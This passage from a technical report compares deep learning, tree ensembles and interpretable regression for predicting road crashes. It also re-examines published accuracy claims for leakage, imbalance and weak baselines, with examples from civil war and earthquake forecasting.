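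Deep networks have no consistent advantage over tree ensembles on these tables. In Florida, the deep network's AUC was 0.010 higher than the forest's in the main results but only 0.001 higher in the second experiment, and its macro-F1 was lower. In Virginia, ExtraTrees beat the neural networks, which beat everything else. In *Transparent deep machine learning framework for predicting traffic crash severity* (2023), a standard neural network performed about as well as two more complex ones, a version with an extra layer for encoding categories and TabNet. The standard network trained in 3.45 seconds, while TabNet needed about 49.

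Part of the reason is that the more elaborate networks are designed for structure that a crash table does not have. A convolutional network detects patterns among neighbouring inputs, which works for images because neighbouring pixels usually show the same object. In a crash table, the order of columns such as weather and lighting is arbitrary. Anowar turned each crash into a small grid for a convolutional network, which had the lowest macro-F1 of all twelve models. Koohfar and Kumar converted categories such as road type into time series for their hybrid model, although each row was a separate crash. The Tennessee study credits its transformer with capturing patterns in time and space, but lists the table's lack of explicit temporal or spatial structure as a limitation.

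Tree ensembles suit these tables better because each split uses one column and depends only on the order of its values. Changing the units therefore doesn't affect the splits, and an extreme traffic volume affects them no more than any other high value. FHWA explains that a random forest becomes more accurate as its individual trees become stronger and less alike, which is why each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data and can use only some of the inputs at each split. Averaging the trees then removes much of the error that each tree makes by fitting chance patterns.

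The same design limits what a forest can predict. It averages outcomes from its training data, so its prediction can never exceed the highest count in those data. This prevents absurd predictions like those of the Texas regression, but it also means that a forest treats a road much busier than any in the data like the busiest roads there. A neural network can predict beyond the range of its training data, with no guarantee that the result is sensible. The Highway Safety Manual's formula can too, but the manual gives the traffic volume above which engineers should not trust it.

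## Comparisons on traffic sensors, images and text

Deep networks are most likely to outperform interpretable models on data that crash tables leave out, such as sensor readings, photographs and written reports. An analyst must turn such data into inputs before a regression can use them. For example, a road sensor might record speeds of 90, 90, 30 and 30 km/h in four successive intervals on one day, when traffic slows once, and 90, 30, 90 and 30 on another, when traffic is stop-and-go. Both days have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 30, so a regression that receives only those two summaries would make the same prediction for both. A deep network that receives the readings in order can learn to distinguish them. A regression could too, if an analyst thought to add the number of speed reversals as an input.

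Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks with refined loss functions*, show how a network can build such features. For each case on Shanghai's expressways, they arranged six traffic measures from three neighbouring road sections over six five-minute intervals in a grid of 108 numbers. A convolutional network slides small sets of weights, called filters, across the grid. A filter can respond to fast traffic running into a slow section at any point in the half hour. A weighted sum can represent the speed difference between two sections at a fixed time, but not the largest such difference over the period.

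Even so, many of these networks use averaged traffic data. The Shanghai detectors report every 20 seconds, and Yu and colleagues combined 15 readings into each five-minute figure, which removes much of the detail a network might use. In *A deep learning approach for real-time crash prediction using vehicle-by-vehicle data*, Pezoa, Varas and Villalobos instead gave convolutional networks both the usual averages and a picture of individual vehicles' movements on an expressway in Santiago, Chile.

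### Logistic regression and deep networks on sensor data

Most real-time studies match each crash with crash-free periods at the same place and time of the week, so a model cannot score well just by learning which junctions or hours are dangerous. This isolates the effect of traffic conditions, but it also discards most of the normal traffic that a working system would have to classify.

Li (2020), in *A Deep Learning Approach for Real-time Crash Risk Prediction at Urban Arterials*, tested models on data that kept the real imbalance between crash and non-crash cases. The study linked a year of speeds, queues, signal timings and weather on four main roads in Orlando, Florida, to 110 crashes. Li's network combined convolutional layers with recurrent ones, which read the time intervals in order and carry information forward. It had the highest AUC (0.932) of six models, which included Bayesian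 logistic regression and XGBoost.

The regression in that comparison was a weighted sum without curves or interactions, so an analyst might have narrowed the network's lead by adding them. Li also made a separate row for each minute of the danger period, which turned the 110 crashes into 432 rows. If a random split put rows from one crash in both the training and test data, the test may also have favoured flexible models such as the network, which could match near copies.

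Other comparisons had similar results but are less informative about the size of the gap. In *Real-time crash prediction on expressways using deep generative models*, Cai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues fitted logistic regression, a support vector machine and two neural networks to expressway data that they had balanced in three ways. A convolutional network was the most accurate of the twelve models. *Real-Time Crash Risk Prediction using Long Short-Term Memory Recurrent Neural Network* compared a recurrent network with a conditional logistic model at junctions with traffic lights. Li reports that the network's recall was 60.67%, much better than the regression's, but does not give either model's false-alarm rate.

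Even when deep learning is the most accurate method, its predictions may not be useful. On a Greek motorway, *Comparing Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods for Real-Time Crash Prediction* (2019) found that a deep network was the best of seven models, with an AUC of only 0.641. Naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from each input separately, did surprisingly well. *A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models* (2020) describes an elaborate network whose hourly predictions had limited accuracy, and argues against complex models in this field because they generalise less easily to new conditions.

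The specialised structure of a convolutional network also added little in Shanghai. Yu and colleagues compared a convolutional network with an ordinary neural network on five mixtures of crash and crash-free cases. The difference in AUC ranged from 0.007 in favour of the convolutional network to 0.006 in favour of the ordinary one. They did not fit a logistic regression to the same data, and the older regression results they list come from other roads.

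Basso, Basso and colleagues, in *Real-time crash prediction in an urban expressway using disaggregated data*, show how far a readable formula can go when analysts understand the traffic. They studied the evening rush hour on 4.7 km of the Santiago expressway, where 39 of 13,029 five-minute periods preceded a crash. Their best model was

log(p/(1 − p)) = −4.287 − 0.000299 × D² − 0.0000558 × C × U²

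where D is the downstream speed, U is the upstream speed and C is the change in upstream density since the previous period. The last term is an interaction. If density falls by 3, a little more than its standard deviation, the odds of a crash rise by 83% when upstream traffic moves at 60 km/h, but by only 16% at 30 km/h. The explanation that Basso and colleagues offer is that drivers leaving a jam speed up to recover lost time and then meet unexpectedly slow traffic.

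Adding the nonlinear terms raised recall from 62.3% to 67.9%, a gain of only about two of the 39 crashes, with false alarms in 20.9% of periods in both cases. Basso and colleagues also tried a support vector machine, a black box, which reached 69.1% but had a false-alarm rate of 28.4%. These figures are averages over 300 random splits of the data. A single split would have been misleading, because the model predicted every crash in the first one they tried. The formula also worked in two later months, with a recall of 75.0% and a false-alarm rate of 22.5%.

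### What a balanced test hides

Suppose a share π of periods end in a crash, and a model has recall r and false-alarm rate f. Its precision depends on all three:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

A model with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a precision of 89% in a sample that is half crashes. If only one five-minute window in 100,000 has a crash, about one in 12,500 of its alarms is correct. For one alarm in ten to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.007%.

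Such an alarm still multiplies the estimated odds of a crash by r/f, which is 8 here, and that could justify a minor response such as a warning sign. But the sign would be lit for a tenth of the day, and drivers might learn to ignore it.

The last two columns below apply the same arithmetic to published results.

| Model | Crash-free cases per crash | Recall | False-alarm rate | Increase in odds after an alarm | Alarms per correct one |
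|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Santiago (Basso and colleagues) | 333 | 67.9% | 20.9% | 3.2 times | 104 |
| Hybrid network, Orlando (Li) | 16,431 | 86.8% | 13.2% | 6.6 times | 2,500 |
| Convolutional network, Shanghai (Yu and colleagues) | 100 | 66.8% | 3.8% | 18 times | 7 |

The rows can't be used to rank the models, because the roads and the units differ. Li's data has one case per minute for short stretches of road, while Basso and colleagues chose the most crash-prone part of their expressway. Yu and colleagues chose a ratio of 100 crash-free cases per crash, but their full data has 205, which would mean about 13 alarms for each correct one. In Orlando, the network would produce about three hours of false alarms a day for every stretch of road. In Santiago, the regression would produce seven or eight false alarms each evening, on a road with one crash every nine evenings.

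The Shanghai results also show that a fixed threshold can make a model look much worse than it is. As the number of crash-free cases per crash rose from 1 to 100, the recall of the original convolutional network fell from 86.1% to 1.1%, yet its AUC rose slightly, from 0.931 to 0.953. The network still ranked the cases well, but it gave very few of them a probability above 0.5, the threshold for an alarm. Yu and colleagues raised recall to 66.8% by changing how the network weighted its errors in training. The new version's AUC was 0.945, slightly below the original's, so lowering the original's threshold might have worked as well.

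Some studies invent their crash-free cases, which makes the scores even harder to interpret. In *Spatio-Temporal crash Prediction*, Way, Roland and colleagues (2020) predicted crashes in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for blocks of 0.2 square miles and four parts of the day. They created cases with no recorded crash by changing the hour and date of real crashes. On data with equal numbers of crash and no-crash cases, their neural network reached an F1 of 93.68%, with a recall of 92.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. If one case in 100 were a crash, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 14% and an F1 of 24%.

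With another of their methods for creating crash-free cases, F1 was 83.75% when half the cases were crashes, 70.55% when a quarter were and 62.14% when a tenth were, while AUC hardly changed (0.905, 0.914 and 0.92). The steady AUC suggests that the network ranked cases about equally well each time and that F1 fell mainly because crashes were rarer, though Way and colleagues conclude that an even split is best. F1 also depended on which invented cases were used. Removing repeated crash-free cases raised it from 73.15% to 93.68% in the evenly split data that gave the best result.

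Roy, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling*, made "safe" cases by editing copies of crash records that involved pedestrians and cyclists. They improved the weather in 90% of the copies, made the road dry in 85%, improved the lighting in 80% and changed the time to daytime in 70%. A random forest then distinguished the crashes from the edited copies with 75.8% accuracy. A model can do this by detecting the edits, so a SHAP chart in which darkness raises risk may only reflect the researchers' assumption that it does. They acknowledge that the editing biased the model, and they adjust its scores with hand-set penalties, such as 40% for ice.

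Training on a sample of real crash-free periods is less of a problem. If an analyst keeps a random share of them, a logistic regression's weights stay the same on average and only its constant changes. Adding the logarithm of that share to the constant restores the true probabilities. With four crash-free cases per crash instead of Orlando's 16,431, a predicted risk of 50% would correspond to a real risk of about 1 in 4,100. The same correction works for a network if its probabilities are calibrated on the sample. Matching by place and hour makes the correction harder because the share kept then differs between groups.

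### Street views and satellite images

Tang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *From Street Views to Urban Science*, used language models to turn photographs of Manhattan streets into readable inputs. GPT-4o first wrote questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a median strip separates opposing traffic. InternVL2.5-78B, a model that processes both images and text, then answered every question for every photograph. A linear regression related the answers to crash rates, and GPT-4o replaced the questions whose effects were not statistically significant. Predictions were best with about 50 questions.

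Using only these answers, LightGBM had lower errors and a higher R-squared than two deep networks that Tang and colleagues had trained to predict crash rates directly from the images. The networks were ResNet-50, which is convolutional, and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Features named in words can therefore keep the useful content of a photograph.

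But the readable features came from a black box, InternVL2.5-78B, a multimodal model with 78 billion parameters. LightGBM is also a black box. An engineer can read that a street has no median and check the photograph, but cannot follow how the model reached that answer. The comparison also gave the readable features an advantage, because the multimodal model had already learned to recognise medians and crossings in training, while the two image networks had 16,000 street photographs from which to learn which details matter for crashes.

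An expert checked the model's 50 answers about one photograph and found 42 right, three partly right and five wrong. The model reported construction work and a pedestrian refuge island that were not there, and it missed the pedestrian signals. Tang and colleagues say that the errors did not affect the most influential features, but they list pedestrian signals among the safety factors that their method discovered. In 50 more photographs, the model identified lane markings, crossings and medians correctly more than 90% of the time. Larger multimodal models gave better predictions in their tests, so newer ones may well make fewer such errors.

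Some of the replacement questions may also have passed their significance tests by chance, though Tang and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping new questions only if they improved predictions on separate validation images. The associations are not necessarily causal either, since visible pedestrians may predict crashes only because busy streets have more people who could be hit.

Satellite images suit deep networks better, since no one has to decide in advance what to look for. *Beta Distribution Learning for Reliable Roadway Crash Risk Assessment* (Elallaf, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on images of Texas to recognise places where fatal crashes had happened. Its method predicts a distribution of possible risks for each place instead of a single number, and the paper reports that this raises recall by 17% to 23%.

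That gain is over other deep networks of the same basic type, so it says nothing about the accuracy lost with a readable model. It also partly reflects a different balance between missed crashes and false alarms:

| Version | Recall, older and new method | Precision, older and new method | AUC, older and new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image scale | 0.495, 0.607 | 0.498, 0.425 | 0.817, 0.775 |
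| Several image scales | 0.452, 0.531 | 0.673, 0.630 | 0.857, 0.866 |
| Three networks averaged, several scales | 0.517, 0.536 | 0.706, 0.675 | 0.884, 0.876 |

The version with the 23% gain in recall ranked places less accurately than the older method. When Elallaf and colleagues averaged three networks of each kind, the gain shrank to 4% and the older method had the higher AUC. Comparing the network with a regression on traffic volume, speed limit and road type would test what the images add. Satellite images would still be attractive where an agency has no such records, as on many local roads.

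### Crash narratives

Police officers often describe a crash in a few sentences as well as filling in a form. Majidi, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting person-level injury severity using crash narratives*, added these descriptions to tables of Kentucky crashes from 2019 to 2023. They trained 102 tree-ensemble models on different groups of roads and found that models using both the narratives and the tables consistently predicted injury severity better than those using the tables alone.

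Majidi and colleagues turned the text into numbers with either TF-IDF or Word2Vec. TF-IDF gives a word more weight if it appears often in one report but in few others. A common version multiplies the word's frequency in the report by log(N/n), where n of the N reports contain the word. In 10,000 reports, this multiplier is 0.01 for a word found in 9,900 and 4.6 for a word found in 100. Word2Vec represents each word by a list of numbers learned from its context, and no single number in the list has a clear meaning. TF-IDF is the more readable of the two, and XGBoost with TF-IDF was the most accurate combination for most groups of roads. A logistic regression could use the same word weights, but they did not test one.

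Whether the gain is useful depends on the model's purpose. An officer writes the narrative after seeing the injured, so a phrase about an ambulance or a helicopter could reveal the outcome. A model that relies on such phrases would be useless for predicting the severity of future crashes, but it could legitimately fill gaps in old records. Majidi and colleagues partly intend the second use, because more than half of the people in the Kentucky data have no recorded injury level. However, their final models leave out the category "no injury", so they would assign some degree of injury even to people who were unhurt.

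### Pedestrian paths

A driverless car has to predict where people near the road will walk. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2020) tested the very simple rule that each person will keep the speed and direction of their last observed step. For someone walking at 1.4 metres a second, the rule predicts a point 6.7 metres straight ahead after 4.8 seconds, which is how far ahead studies in this field usually predict. The rule outperformed the leading neural networks of the time on standard recordings of pedestrians.

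Schöller and colleagues found that the networks had learned patterns specific to the places in their training data, such as where paths tended to turn, which made predictions worse elsewhere. A person's earlier movements added almost no predictive information beyond their last step. Interactions between pedestrians affect their paths, but were too complex for the networks to predict.

Later networks do better on a common test that counts only the most accurate of a model's 20 predicted paths, but a car cannot know in advance which path that will be. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods for the Application in Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) found that simple models remained competitive when each model had to give a single path. The constant-velocity rule still cannot anticipate a person stopping at the kerb or turning to cross, the cases where a better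 prediction would matter most to a driver.

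## Published accuracy claims re-examined

A re-analysis repeats a published comparison after correcting something, such as a faulty test or a missing competing model. The data and most of the modelling choices stay the same, so any change in the accuracy gap between two models comes from the correction. A re-analysis is therefore better evidence about a particular claim than a new comparison on other roads. It is weaker evidence about a whole field, because researchers are more likely to re-examine surprising results than ordinary ones. Some of the clearest examples are in political science and seismology. In road safety, a paper's own figures are sometimes enough to reveal a fault.

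### A 99.3% accurate model of British crashes

Passarella, Isbatudinia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Comparison of Classification Models for Predicting Crash Severity*, trained seven models on British police records to predict whether a crash was fatal, serious or slight. On data held out for a final test, the random forest was right in 99.3% of cases, XGBoost in 99.0% and logistic regression in 88.8%. They strongly recommend the random forest for practical use. If these figures were sound, an agency that chose logistic regression would give up more than ten percentage points of accuracy.

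One of the 13 inputs is how badly a casualty was hurt. According to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualty statistics*, a collision's severity is that of its most severely injured casualty, so this input contains much of the answer, and an agency that already knew how badly everyone was hurt would not need a prediction. If the casualty died, the crash was fatal by definition, and if the crash had only one casualty, the two severities are always the same. The original files list 117,536 collisions and 153,158 casualties, so at least 69% of the collisions must have had exactly one casualty.

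A second problem is that Passarella and colleagues split the rows at random, although one crash can fill several rows because they matched casualties with vehicles. They put 70% of the rows into training. If a crash fills four rows and one is in the test data, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training data is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. All four rows have the same speed limit, weather, lighting and crash severity, so a flexible model can memorise the crash's severity from the training rows instead of predicting it. Removing invalid and duplicate rows cut the data from 233,565 rows to 64,904, but two rows from the same crash would both remain if, for example, the drivers' ages differed. The researchers do not report how many crashes kept more than one row, so the size of this effect is unknown.

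The third problem is artificial data. Few of the cleaned rows came from fatal crashes, so Passarella and colleagues balanced the classes by removing some rows and adding others with SMOTE. This method creates an artificial case by choosing a point between a real case and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class. Researchers who split their data first can keep artificial cases out of the test. Here the paper describes balancing first and splitting afterwards, and its counts confirm that order:

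| | Fatal | Serious | Slight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned data | 1,298 | 16,722 | 46,884 |
| After balancing | 43,861 | 39,948 | 40,708 |
| Final test set alone | 6,643 | 6,036 | 5,999 |

The final test set has five times as many fatal rows as all the cleaned data, so at least 80% of its fatal rows are artificial. If the split spread the artificial rows evenly, the share is about 97%. The forest labelled 6,617 of the 6,643 fatal rows correctly, but most of them were points lying between cases it had probably seen in training. The nearest-neighbour model, which copies the labels of the most similar training cases, did even better than the forest, at 99.4%, as one would expect on a test full of near copies. Passarella and colleagues rejected this model as probably overfitted because it was 100% accurate on the training data, although the forest was 99.9% accurate on the same data.

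Balancing also removed at least 6,176 rows labelled "slight". If the method targeted rows that resembled another class, as some common methods do, it removed the cases that were hardest to classify from the test.

Before any balancing, the researchers' baseline model was 93% accurate, compared with 72% for labelling every row "slight". Even the 93% overstates real performance, because casualty severity was still an input and rows from one crash could still appear in both the training and test data. For comparison, only about a third of the British crashes that Le's LightGBM model flagged as severe were actually severe.

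The ten-point gap between the forest and the regression could shrink, disappear or reverse in a sound test. Such a test would leave out casualty severity, keep all rows from the same crash together in either the training set or the test set, and balance only the training set.

### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, call such faults leakage. They define it as a false relationship between the inputs and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship is absent in real use, so the test score is usually too high. They gathered 22 papers that had found errors in machine-learning research, and these papers identified leakage in 294 studies across 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the count a lower bound, since most of the reviewers read the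 studies without checking their code. The studies were not a representative sample, so the count does not show what share of studies have leakage.

They distinguish eight types. The examples below apply them to crash research.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Testing a forest on the crashes used to train it |
| Preparing training and test data together | Creating artificial crashes before the split |
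| Choosing inputs with the test data | Keeping the inputs that predict best across all crashes, then testing on some of those crashes |
| Duplicates | The same record on both sides of the split |
| Illegitimate inputs | Predicting crash severity from casualty severity |
| Training on the future | Training on crashes from 2023 to "forecast" those of 2021 |
| Related cases on both sides | Different years of one road segment, a possible cause of the very high score in the Virginia Tech study |
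| Unrepresentative test data | Quoting the precision from a sample that is half crashes as if it applied to a normal road |

### Civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also corrected the leakage in one field, civil war prediction, and reran the comparisons. They found 12 recent papers with a separate test set and complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models were better than logistic regression, and they found errors only in those four. All four had appeared in leading political science journals. The next table gives AUCs for three of them. The regression in each row is the one that did best after the correction.

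| Study | Regression, with leakage | Regression, corrected | Complex model, with leakage | Complex model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Wang (2019) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The complex models are random forests in the first two rows and AdaBoost, a boosted tree ensemble, in the third. Their leads of 0.13 to 0.14 almost disappeared, and the regression scored higher in two studies. The regressions were also at a disadvantage because political scientists had designed them to explain past wars and had not tuned them for prediction.

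*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), the preprint of the study, traces the error to the way missing values were filled in. More than 95% of the values in Muchlinski and colleagues' test data were missing. They filled the gaps with a method that used the outcomes, so the filled-in values carried information about whether a war had started. Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect with simulated data in which half the cases were wars and the single input averaged one standard deviation higher in those cases. No model can be right more than about 69% of the time on such data. But as they deleted more of the values and filled them in by the same method, the forest's test accuracy kept rising.

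The corrected scores in the first row are enough to reject the original claim, but they are poor evidence of how well anyone can predict wars, because the test data still consisted mostly of guessed values. Kapoor and Narayanan also note in the preprint that nobody could have found these errors by reading the four papers. Finding them required the code, which many researchers do not share.

Nine of the 12 papers also gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models, so the differences they reported could be due to chance. One of them reported an AUC of 0.85 on test data with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that figure, which is too wide to distinguish the model's performance from that of its competitors.

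### Whether leakage favours flexible models

Leakage can raise any model's score, but some kinds help flexible models more. In the civil war data, the filled-in values for years of peace fell in a narrow band. A forest can isolate a band with two splits, but a logistic regression with one weight per input could not use the pattern. In Wang's data, the leakage raised AdaBoost's AUC by 0.12 and left the regression's almost unchanged.

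A GAM could also have fitted that band, so the advantage comes from flexibility, which some interpretable models also have. Plotting the curve would have given the analyst a chance to notice an implausible spike.

Other leaks help simple and complex models about equally. In the fourth civil war study, by Kaufman and colleagues (2019), several inputs, such as the number of civil wars in progress, were close substitutes for the outcome. Even a simple model can use such an input, because it needs only a single weight to do so. Correcting the study lowered AdaBoost's accuracy from 99.0% to 97.4% and logistic regression's from 98.7% to 97.2%, so the gap between them only narrowed from 0.3 to 0.2 percentage points.

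The British crash study has both kinds of leak. Casualty severity would help every model, which may be why even the regression reached 89%. The near copies would mainly help models that can memorise small regions of the data, such as the forest and the nearest-neighbour model. They probably caused much of the ten-point gap, though only a new test could confirm this.

### Weak competitors and bad tuning

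Even without leakage, a comparison can mislead if one model is poorly tuned. Kaufman and colleagues included a lasso, a regression that shrinks its weights and can drop inputs altogether. They chose its penalty badly, so every weight became zero and the model predicted peace every time. Its accuracy was 86.2%, nearly 13 points below AdaBoost's, which made a short, readable regression look useless for this task. With a standard method for choosing the penalty, and without the leaking inputs, the lasso reached 97.5%, very slightly ahead of AdaBoost.

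The simplest baseline was also weak. It always predicted peace, which was right 86.1% of the time. Predicting that each country would stay as it was the year before was right 97.5% of the time, and none of the corrected models beat that.

Alim (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, found a similar fault in his own earlier work. He had built a neural network to predict weekly earthquake counts in a grid of cells over the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains. The network learned a separate adjustment for each cell, so it could account for places that always have more earthquakes. When he also gave the linear model a separate constant for each cell, the network's remaining advantage was 3.4% of the error measure and was not statistically significant. That advantage came from one case out of 4,420, a single week in a single cell, and without it the network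 was 0.7% worse. The same correction would be worth trying on crash frequency, where tree ensembles may also distinguish individual sites.

### The dispute over aftershocks

The best-known dispute over a weak comparison model is about predicting where aftershocks happen. In 2018 DeVries, Viégas, Wattenberg and Meade published a deep network in *Nature* that predicted which areas around a large earthquake would have aftershocks. They divided the areas around 199 earthquakes into about 131,000 cells and calculated how the earthquake had changed the stress in the rock at each cell. The network took 12 numbers describing that change and passed them through six layers of 50 units to a single output, using 13,451 weights and constants in total.

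The network had an AUC of 0.85. The standard physical rule for aftershocks, the Coulomb failure criterion, had 0.58, which is close to guessing. The press reported the result as a breakthrough for AI in earthquake prediction.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019) review the episode and their own re-analysis of it in *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*. They first tried smaller networks on the same 12 inputs, and one with a single layer of 30 units (421 parameters) did as well as the original. They then fitted a logistic regression to a single input, the sum of the absolute values of the six stress changes. This model has only two parameters, a weight and a constant, and also reached about 0.85.

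Their final version uses no stress calculation at all:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ − β₁ log r + β₂ log d

Here p is the probability of an aftershock in a cell, r is the cell's distance from the fault rupture and d is the average distance that the fault slipped. If β₁ were 2, doubling r would divide the odds of an aftershock by four. This model has three parameters and does about as well as the deep network. Its formula follows a pattern seismologists already knew, that aftershocks become rarer with distance from the rupture according to a power law.

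Mignan and Broccardo explain why a simple model was enough. The 12 inputs were the absolute values of the six stress changes and the negatives of those values. Taking absolute values removes the sign of each stress change, which a deep network cannot recover, so the inputs mainly reflect how close the cell is to the earthquake and how large the earthquake was.

DeVries and colleagues had partly anticipated this result, reporting that three simple measures of stress, including the sum that Mignan and Broccardo used, had AUCs similar to the network's. They were also, as far as Mignan and Broccardo know, the first in this field to look for a physical meaning in a network's predictions. On that view, the network was useful for finding better measures of stress than the Coulomb criterion, and scientists could discard it afterwards. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it does not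 support using 13,451 parameters to make the forecasts.

The rest of the field had similar weaknesses. Mignan and Broccardo found 77 papers that used neural networks to predict earthquakes. Almost all claimed success, but only 47% compared the network with any baseline. Some of the scores would be possible without any warning signs in the data. They simulated earthquakes with no foreshock signal and predicted large ones from the past rate of earthquakes alone. Recall minus the false-alarm rate, a common score in this field, reached 0.67 in the best case. One of the most cited networks had a perfect score of 1 for earthquakes above magnitude 7, but its test period contained only two such earthquakes.

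### Neural networks and the standard earthquake model

Forecasting when and where earthquakes will occur is a harder test, because the simple competitor is strong. The Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) model treats every earthquake as a possible trigger of others. In its simplest form, the expected number of earthquakes per day is

rate = μ + Σ K e^(α(m − m₀)) (t + c)^(−p)

where μ is a constant background rate and the sum runs over all past earthquakes. Each has a magnitude m and happened t days ago, and m₀ is the smallest magnitude counted. In Mignan and Broccardo's simulations, K is 0.08, α is 2.04, c is 0.011, p is 1.08 and m₀ is 3. With those values, a magnitude 6 earthquake adds 36 earthquakes a day to the rate after one day and three a day after ten. A magnitude 5 earthquake adds fewer than five a day after one day. An engineer could check any term by hand, though adding up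 thousands of them takes a computer.

*EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) compared ETAS with five neural models previously presented as successful at forecasting earthquakes, none of which had been compared with it before. Several had been tested on a benchmark of Japanese earthquakes that alternated training and test periods, so a model could learn from the aftershocks of an earthquake it was supposed to forecast. The benchmark also left out the months around the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011, treating it as an outlier.

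None of the five models outperformed ETAS overall on Californian data split by date. For the two that could simulate whole days of earthquakes, Stockman and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each day and checked whether the real number of earthquakes fell within the simulations' plausible range. A perfect model would pass on about 95% of days.

| Area | ETAS | SMASH (neural) | DSTPP (neural) |
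|---|---|---|---|
| All California | 95.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| Southern California | 92.6% | 69.6% | 27.4% |
| San Jacinto fault zone | 88.3% | 69.3% | 0.5% |

This comparison was also uneven, but here the neural networks were at a disadvantage. ETAS uses the magnitude of every past earthquake, while none of the five networks used magnitudes to set the rate of later ones. Some networks considered only the last 20 earthquakes. The networks did worst after large earthquakes, when magnitude matters most, and sometimes did better than ETAS in quiet periods, when ETAS's constant background rate is too rigid. Two earlier networks that did use magnitudes had moderately outperformed a version of ETAS that predicts only timing.

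Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, fed a neural network the output of ETAS, an interpretable model, along with the times and magnitudes of the last 20 earthquakes. The combined model predicted the timing of earthquakes in an Italian sequence from 2016 and 2017 better than ETAS did, provided that it also received the smaller earthquakes. It also had the best timing score in five Californian catalogues when they included the smallest earthquakes tested. Under these conditions, using ETAS alone made timing predictions measurably less accurate. The combined model did not consistently improve on the standard formula for magnitudes, and it cannot replace ETAS in producing hazard maps because it ignores location.

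A simpler change to a model can matter as much as using a neural network. In Alim's data, individual cells had three or more earthquakes in a week six times. Under a version of ETAS with Poisson variation, the expected number of such counts was only 0.72. Adding one dispersion parameter, which plays the same role as k in the Highway Safety Manual, raised it to 4.45.

### Later years and other regions

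A crash model's coefficients can differ from one period to another, which researchers call temporal instability. The usual check is to fit a regression to each period separately and another to both together. Suppose the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, is −2,600 for the first period, −2,610 for the second and −5,240 for the combined model. The two separate models total −5,210, which is 30 higher, and the test statistic is twice that difference, or 60. If the model has ten coefficients and none had changed, the statistic would exceed 18.3 only 5% of the time, so the coefficients have probably changed. With hundreds of thousands of crashes, this test can detect changes too small to affect any decision, so an analyst should also compare the models' predictions.

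The change may be on the roads or in the records. Mannering and colleagues suggest that safer cars could alter who drives in bad weather. British police officers used to judge whether an injury was serious. According to the Department for Transport, a growing number of forces now record the type of injury, and a computer system assigns the severity. The forces switched at different times, so the same injury could count as slight in one county and serious in another. Like Utah's redesigned crash form, this change in recording can mislead a model trained on older records or on records from another region.

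An analyst can see such changes directly in a regression, for example when the odds ratio for darkness falls from 2 to 1.5. A tree ensemble has no equivalent number, so the practical check is to train it on early years, test it on later ones and see how far its score falls. Any type of model can take this test. Kapoor and Narayanan's preprint applies it to the corrected models from Wang's study, first with all the years shuffled together and then with training on years before 1988 and testing on the rest:

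| Model | AUC, shuffled years | AUC, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Regression (Fearon and Laitin) | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Regression (Collier and Hoeffler) | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Regression (Hegre and Sambanis) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| AdaBoost | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.81 | 0.75 |

All three tree ensembles lost 0.05 or 0.06 in AUC, while no regression lost more than 0.01. A likely reason is that the ensembles had learned details specific to the years they trained on. But the later years had only about 29 outbreaks of war, which gives each AUC a standard error of roughly 0.05. The pattern is suggestive, but the three ensembles are similar, so their losses are weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

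Simple models can also fail badly on later data. Alim trained his models on data up to the end of 2023 and tested them on earthquakes from 2024 to September 2026. One of the regressions, a negative binomial model, predicted far too many earthquakes. Alim concludes that the models differed on new data mainly in how they extrapolated beyond the range of the training data. The Texas junction regression probably also extrapolated poorly.

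Models can also lose accuracy when they are used in a new place. Kapoor and Narayanan cite networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's images and did worse at another because the hospitals produced their images in slightly different ways. There is little direct evidence on whether interpretable or black-box crash models keep their accuracy better in a new place.

### Checks for reading a comparison

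A reader can make most of these checks with only the paper and a calculator.

- Work out the score of the simplest possible prediction, such as the most common class, zero crashes or last year's outcome.
- For each input, ask whether anyone would know its value at the moment of prediction.
- Compare the number of rare cases in the test set with the number in the original records. If the test set has more, some of its cases are artificial or repeated.
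- Find out what the researchers split. All rows from one crash, and usually all years from one site, should be on the same side, unless the model is meant to forecast known sites, in which case the test years should come last.
- Check that the readable model had the same inputs as the black box, including any adjustment for each site, and that the researchers tuned both with similar care.
- Count the severe crashes in the test set. A few dozen are too few to detect a small difference in AUC.

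## Benchmarks and pooled reviews from other fields

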